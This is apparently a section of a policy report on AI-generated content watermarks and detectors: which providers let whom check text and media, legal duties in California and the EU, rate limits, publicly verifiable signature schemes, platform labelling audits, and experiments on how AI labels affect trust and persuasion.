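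California's hosting rule could restrict access more directly. A site with thousands of image and audio models may find it cheaper to remove models that might not comply, or block Californians from downloading them, than to test each one. That would also affect people who want to mark their output. Claremont Graduate University's plan to watermark the text its students generate, for example, requires a model the university can run itself.

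## Who can use the detectors and what the results change

On 2 December 2026, Mistral opened a web page where anyone can check text for the company's watermark and files for signed metadata. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announced the page and a programming interface for the same checks. OpenAI and Anthropic still let only approved users test text.

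The page appeared on the day Byrne published Scott Aaronson's complaint that the public has no effective detection tools, and it weakens that complaint only slightly. Suppose Mistral's models wrote 5% of the AI-generated stories a magazine receives, all of Mistral's stories are marked, and Mistral's detector catches 90% of them. An editor with access to no other detector would recognise 4.5% of the AI-generated stories.

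### Access by company and medium

OpenAI has a public web tool for checking images and audio, and since 31 July developers have been able to build those checks into their own software. Rijo reports that OpenAI decides case by case on applications to use its text detector. Approved users learn only whether the detector found an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the person who generated the text or what they asked for.

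OpenAI also plans to release its text watermarking technology as open source. Outsiders could then study the method and run it with their own keys, but they still couldn't check a ChatGPT essay, because that requires OpenAI's key.

Anthropic offers a free public checker for the signed metadata that Claude attaches to files. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use its text detector. Businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act can use it too. Granta could presumably apply as a media organisation. A novelist who wants to know whether Claude's corrections left a mark in her manuscript isn't on the list, though Anthropic says it plans to widen access.

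Anthropic's detector covers more text than it did in August because the company has added watermarks to many older models. In six of those models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings.

In *SynthID Detector* (2025), Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli announced a portal for identifying content generated by Google's AI, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. That November, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025) announced that anyone could upload a picture to Google's Gemini chatbot and ask whether Google's AI had made or edited it. Google extended the feature to short videos a month later.

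| Provider | Text | Other media |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Anyone can check images and audio |
| Anthropic | Approved organisations and some business customers | Anyone can check files for signed metadata |
| Google | Restricted | Anyone can check images and short videos |
| Mistral | Anyone | Anyone can check files for signed metadata |

Meta and Microsoft have signed the Code, so they have promised free public checks for the images, audio and video that people may come across, and checks for text that are open to at least vetted users. Both companies use C2PA metadata, which any C2PA reader can display if it is still in the file. xAI has not signed, but California's law requires it to offer Californians a free tool for checking images, audio and video. The law does not require xAI to let anyone check text written by its chatbot, Grok.

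These promises exceeded the tools available in the summer. Gonzalez (2026) pointed out this gap in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, published in Compliance Week two weeks after the California Act took effect. The August audit by Indicator and WITNESS, described earlier, found the same gap.

### What a negative result from Mistral covers

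Mistral's public page shows how much a detector's coverage depends on settings its users never see. Text from Vibe, Mistral's own assistant, always carries the mark. For businesses that build products on Mistral's models through its programming interface, Mistral leaves marking off by default because some may prefer their own marking system. These businesses can switch it on or off for each request.

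Suppose half of the text from Mistral's models comes from Vibe, all of it marked, and half comes from other companies' products, with only a fifth of it marked. Then 60% of the total is marked. A detector that catches 90% of marked text would find 54% of all the text before any editing.

Customers who run Mistral's models on their own servers can also use the marking tools, but they supply their own secret values and have to store their own keys. Mistral's page can't be expected to recognise text marked with a key Mistral doesn't hold, and a customer who loses an old key can no longer recognise text marked with it.

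California has a rule for a related problem with images, audio and video. According to Morrison Foerster, if a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the licensed system so that it no longer complies, the provider must end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. This replaces the 2024 revocation rule. But the provider doesn't have to monitor its licensees, so a detector may keep missing a product's output until someone reports it.

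The detector on Mistral's page doesn't distinguish a fully marked text from a marked passage inside other writing, so it may flag a whole document when a model wrote only part of it. An editor who gets a positive result could have a machine-written story or a human-written one with a generated synopsis at the top.

### Why companies keep text detectors closed

Stellman (2026) says in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies keep their detectors and keys under tight control. The key needs the strongest protection, because anyone who has it can add the watermark to text the model never wrote. A detector that runs on the company's servers doesn't reveal the key directly, but its answers still reveal some information.

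Xiang Li of the textGrain team warned that people with unlimited access to a detector could keep revising a text until the detector stopped finding the mark. But in the Meta-led experiments described earlier, rewriting was only modestly more effective with a yes-or-no detector than without one.

Mistral evidently considered this drawback acceptable. If its watermark holds up about as well as its rivals' after a year of public checks, OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to argue that opening a text detector to the public would ruin it.

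Few people can find out how well a closed detector works. Checking a very low false positive rate takes a lot of text. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human-written texts, its true false positive rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. An auditor therefore needs about 300 clean results to confirm a rate below 1%. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, which would take ten months at 1,000 checks a day.

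The company also decides who can use the detector. A researcher who has published unflattering results may worry that the company will refuse their next application, even if it handles applications fairly. A regulator could remove this doubt by choosing the auditors and requiring the company to let them run enough checks. The auditors could then publish error rates for different lengths, languages and amounts of editing, which would be far more useful to teachers and editors than a single figure from the company. They would reveal very little about the key, because they would report totals and not results for individual texts.

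### Limits on the number of checks

One compromise is to open the detector to everyone but limit how often each person can use it. OpenAI limits use of its programming interface for images and audio, and organisations can apply for higher limits.

For text, a simple daily limit mainly hinders legitimate users. With a limit of 50 checks a day, a lecturer with 300 essays would need six days, or 30 if she tested each essay for five companies' marks through a shared service with the same limit. A student testing successive drafts of one essay may need only a dozen checks. The limit would hinder a propaganda campaign more, since testing 10,000 posts would take 200 days or a large number of accounts.

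A limit on accounts works only if people can't easily open new ones, so the company would want to know who its users are. California's Act forbids providers from demanding personal information they don't strictly need for compliance. The Act doesn't cover text, but a company that runs one tool for every medium would still have to follow the rule for images.

A better-targeted limit would apply to repeated checks of almost the same text. To spot them, the provider would have to store something about earlier submissions, such as fingerprints of short passages. The Code commits signatories to delete uploads immediately, but allows some use of them to prevent abuse. It is unclear whether storing a fingerprint falls within that exception. A teacher who checks thirty essays that all quote the same poem could also trigger the limit by accident.

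Providers can also make each answer less informative. The Meta-led team found detailed scores much more dangerous than a plain yes or no. But a plain yes doesn't show how strong the evidence is. At a threshold of 2.5, the green-list examples with a *z* of 2.8 and 5.7 would both get a yes, and a teacher couldn't tell the result that deserves caution from the one that is almost certainly right about the mark. A provider could report two levels, weak and strong, which would restore some of this information but also give evaders slightly more of it.

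Vetted access avoids most of these problems but brings back the delays and exclusions discussed earlier. Developers could combine it with a public tool that gives simple answers and tightly limits the number of checks, while approved universities and newsrooms get fuller results and more checks.

### Watermarks that anyone can read

C2PA metadata doesn't need a secret detector, because one key signs the record and a different, public key checks it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) showed in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that a language model's text can carry the same kind of signature in its wording.

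The model first writes an opening passage as usual. The software reduces this passage to a fingerprint and signs it with the provider's secret key, which produces a string of 0s and 1s. The rest of the text encodes that string. For each digit, the model generates a short run of tokens, and the software applies a public formula that turns any run into a 0 or a 1. If the result matches the digit, the software keeps the run. Otherwise, the model generates another. About half of all runs match, so each digit takes two attempts on average.

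Anyone can check the text by applying the formula to each run, reading off the string and testing it against the opening passage with the public key. No company has to approve the request or see the document. An ordinary writer has essentially no chance of producing a valid signature by accident, and a forger can't make one for a new text without the secret key. An accused student could therefore check the result without trusting the provider, if the student had the same text as the university.

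The scheme needs long texts. If a signature has 320 digits and each takes four tokens, it fills 1,280 tokens, or about 960 words, on top of the passage it signs. Most chatbot answers are shorter than that. The model also has to write everything in the signature part about twice, which makes that part slower and more expensive to generate.

Editing is a worse problem, because the signature is designed to become invalid if the signed content changes at all. If an editor has just a 0.1% chance of changing each of 1,280 tokens, the chance that they all stay the same is 0.999^1280, or about 28%. Error-correcting codes, which add spare digits, can repair some damage to the signature but not a changed word in the passage that the model signed.

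Meta's idea of publishing part of the key allows a statistical public test, which weakens gradually as people edit the text and can work on shorter passages than the signature. But it offers much weaker protection against forgery. The signature would be better for a news agency that wants to prove a bulletin came unaltered from its own AI system, while a university checking essays would be better off with the partly public watermark, because students edit their text.

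In either case, people who want to remove the mark can see whether they have succeeded. No form of public reading avoids this.

### One detector for each company

A product's name can lead people to try the wrong company's detector. Claude's text carries Anthropic's watermark even when a business uses the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Someone reading text from an assistant hosted by Microsoft might reasonably look to Microsoft for a detector, but only Anthropic's would find this watermark.

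Vibe creates the reverse problem, because Mistral marks the output of nearly all the models it hosts there, including other companies' models. Its detector could therefore correctly report a Mistral mark in a text that another developer's model wrote. That result still helps someone trace which service produced the text, but it doesn't show which model wrote it.

Even when companies share a watermarking technology, people may have to check each company's detector. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for images and audio, but says its tool checks for SynthID watermarks that originated from OpenAI. A newsroom with a suspicious photograph still has to try Google's detector separately. OpenAI has said since May that it wants to support verification across companies.

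The signatories to the Code have until February 2027 to arrange something better, and they have two main options. A shared verifier is a single service that runs or contacts every company's detector. A common standard lets any compatible program read every company's marks, as any web browser can open any website.

The standard already works for metadata. One C2PA reader can display records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, as well as from a camera, and show who signed each one. The reader needs a list of trusted signers, since anyone can create a key and sign a false statement. OpenAI has gone through C2PA's conformance process so that other platforms can recognise its signatures. Whoever runs such a list has some power over small developers, who may find it hard to get on it.

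Text watermarks suit a standard less well, because companies would have to share a secret key, which creates the risk of leaks described earlier. A shared verifier would let each company use its own key. The verifier could send the text to every provider and collect the answers, but a newspaper checking a leaked document would then be sending it to ten companies instead of one. The verifier could avoid this by holding all the keys itself, but that would bring back the risk that one security failure affects every company.

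A forwarding service would also return incomplete results at times. If ten detectors are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, all ten will respond in about 90% of searches. The service would have to show which companies had not replied, or users would mistake a missing answer for a negative one. It would also have to account for the chance of a false positive rising with the number of detectors.

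Hof points to a difficulty that is more political than technical. Many independent providers have to cooperate in a system that nobody governs. They would have to agree on who pays, who may join and what happens when a company withdraws. A provider with a weak watermark also has some reason not to want its results shown on the same page as its competitors'.

It would be sensible to use the open standard for files and, for text, a shared verifier run by an organisation that doesn't sell AI models. The text service would probably have to start with vetted users, since one careless participant could expose the others to unlimited checks. Srinivasan set a realistic aim for this kind of system, to identify most AI-generated content by making evasion harder.

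### Whether platforms pass the signals on

Most people who see an AI-made video never use a detector. They depend on the platform to read the mark and show a notice. In 2025, before California's and the EU's rules applied, platforms mostly failed to do so.

That October, Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post posted one video made with OpenAI's Sora, whose files carried C2PA metadata, to eight social apps. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real* reports that only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was AI-generated, and that it put the notice in the video's description, where many people would not look.

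One video can't show how often a platform fails. A larger audit by Indicator the same month, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering*, used 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Many of these companies had publicly backed provenance standards, so a company's support for a standard didn't reliably mean that users saw labels on its platform.

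Suppose a platform labels 30% of AI-made posts and half of its viewers notice the labels. Viewers would then notice a label in only 15% of their views of AI-made posts. A better watermark wouldn't raise that figure if the platform doesn't check for it. A law that requires a good detector can therefore leave most viewers no better informed until platforms are required to use one.

California's duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027. Repeating the two tests after that date would be a simple way to see whether the duties work. Auditors should separately count posts that have lost their metadata, because the law doesn't require platforms to look for every watermark.

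### Whether labels weaken persuasion

Seeing the label may still not change what people think. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by showing 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

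The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they intended to share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so the lack of effect was not due to people missing the labels.

This doesn't prove the effect was zero. Each group had about 530 people. If individual changes of opinion typically varied by 20 points, chance alone would often produce a difference of about a point between groups, and the experiment could easily have missed a true effect of 2 points. But it would probably have detected an effect large enough to cancel half of the persuasion.

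The result weakens the hope that labels will make AI-written propaganda less persuasive. The readers' response was also fairly reasonable, since a good argument for paying student athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it, and readers can judge it for themselves. The label also described the model as an expert, which may have made it more reassuring than a plain notice of AI origin.

### Labels on true content

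People can't judge a news headline by its reasoning in the same way, since they have to trust whoever reported the event. Labels do matter for headlines, as Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*. In two experiments with 4,976 participants in the US and UK, people rated headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing when they were labeled AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them.

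The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false, so people did not take "AI-generated" to mean "untrue". Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. Writers who use Claude to translate or polish their work worry that readers will make the same mistake.

A label that reduces belief only slightly can still prevent many true beliefs if most labelled content is true. Suppose a platform labels 1,000 headlines, of which 200 are false, and 100 people read each one. If the label stops 3 of those 100 people from believing the headline, it prevents 600 false beliefs and 2,400 true ones. The trade-off is better if most of the labelled content is false, or if the false headlines are much more harmful than the true ones are useful. Labelled content is unlikely to be mostly false if the label covers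 everything made or edited with AI, because so many people use AI for ordinary editing.

Giving readers more information can reduce the loss of trust caused by an AI label. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed news articles to 1,483 Americans. People trusted the news less when a label attributed it to AI, even though they didn't rate the articles themselves as less accurate or fair. Adding a list of each article's sources largely removed this loss of trust. A newspaper can add such a list to its own articles, but a watermark detector can't because it has no information about their sources.

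*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) came closer to testing what a C2PA reader shows. In the study, 595 people in the US and UK saw social media posts with and without records of the pictures' origins and edits. The records often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when the records showed that a picture combined several images. This is the clearest support among these experiments for giving people provenance data.

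In the same experiment, incomplete or invalid records sometimes led people to disbelieve truthful pictures. Participants confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. Ordinary resizing or conversion can break metadata, so a platform that shows a warning for every broken record could cast doubt on many genuine photographs.

### Warnings about deepfakes

Video raises a different problem, because people may remember what they saw even after learning that it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three online experiments, each with a couple of hundred people, in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty, including some who had seen a warning and believed it.

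These experiments were small and used invented cases, and participants had little other evidence. People who already know a politician's record may react differently. Still, the finding suggests that voters who watch a fake confession may not fully discount it even after a detector correctly flags it. A platform that blocks or delays a harmful fake could do more good than one that labels it.

### Unlabelled content

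Labels can also affect how people judge items without them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested fact-checkers' warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Among 5,271 participants, false headlines with a warning seemed somewhat less accurate, but false headlines without one seemed more accurate than they did to people who had seen no warnings. A second experiment with 1,568 participants found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing.

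Those experiments used warnings that a headline was disputed, which is stronger than a label marking it as AI-generated, so AI labels may have a smaller effect. Still, the result supports FIRE's warning about false reassurance, which is most serious on platforms that label only 30% of AI-made posts.

When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some of the true headlines as verified, the false reassurance disappeared and even reversed slightly. An unmarked headline now looked unchecked instead of approved. This somewhat supports California's plan to have cameras mark real photographs and AI companies mark generated ones.

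Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns that people may place too much confidence in content marked as genuine. This confidence would be misplaced in a signed photograph of a staged scene. Platforms could reduce the risk by stating only what the signature establishes, such as which camera recorded the picture and on what date, and by avoiding words like "verified" that viewers may take as a judgement on the scene.

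### People who choose to check

In all of these experiments, people saw a label or record they hadn't asked for. Someone who opens a detector already has a suspicion and often a decision to make. A reporter who finds OpenAI's watermark in a photograph of a flood can drop the picture before readers see it, and then it doesn't matter how much a label would have changed their beliefs.

A survey of beliefs also can't measure how schools act on results. A flag that shifts a teacher's opinion only slightly may still start a misconduct case if the school's rules treat any flag as grounds for one. To learn what public detectors change, researchers would have to compare schools or newsrooms that have access with similar ones that don't, and count the investigations, mistaken accusations and undetected fakes in each group. OpenAI and Anthropic could make this comparison possible by approving applicants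 in random order while they are still letting users in gradually.
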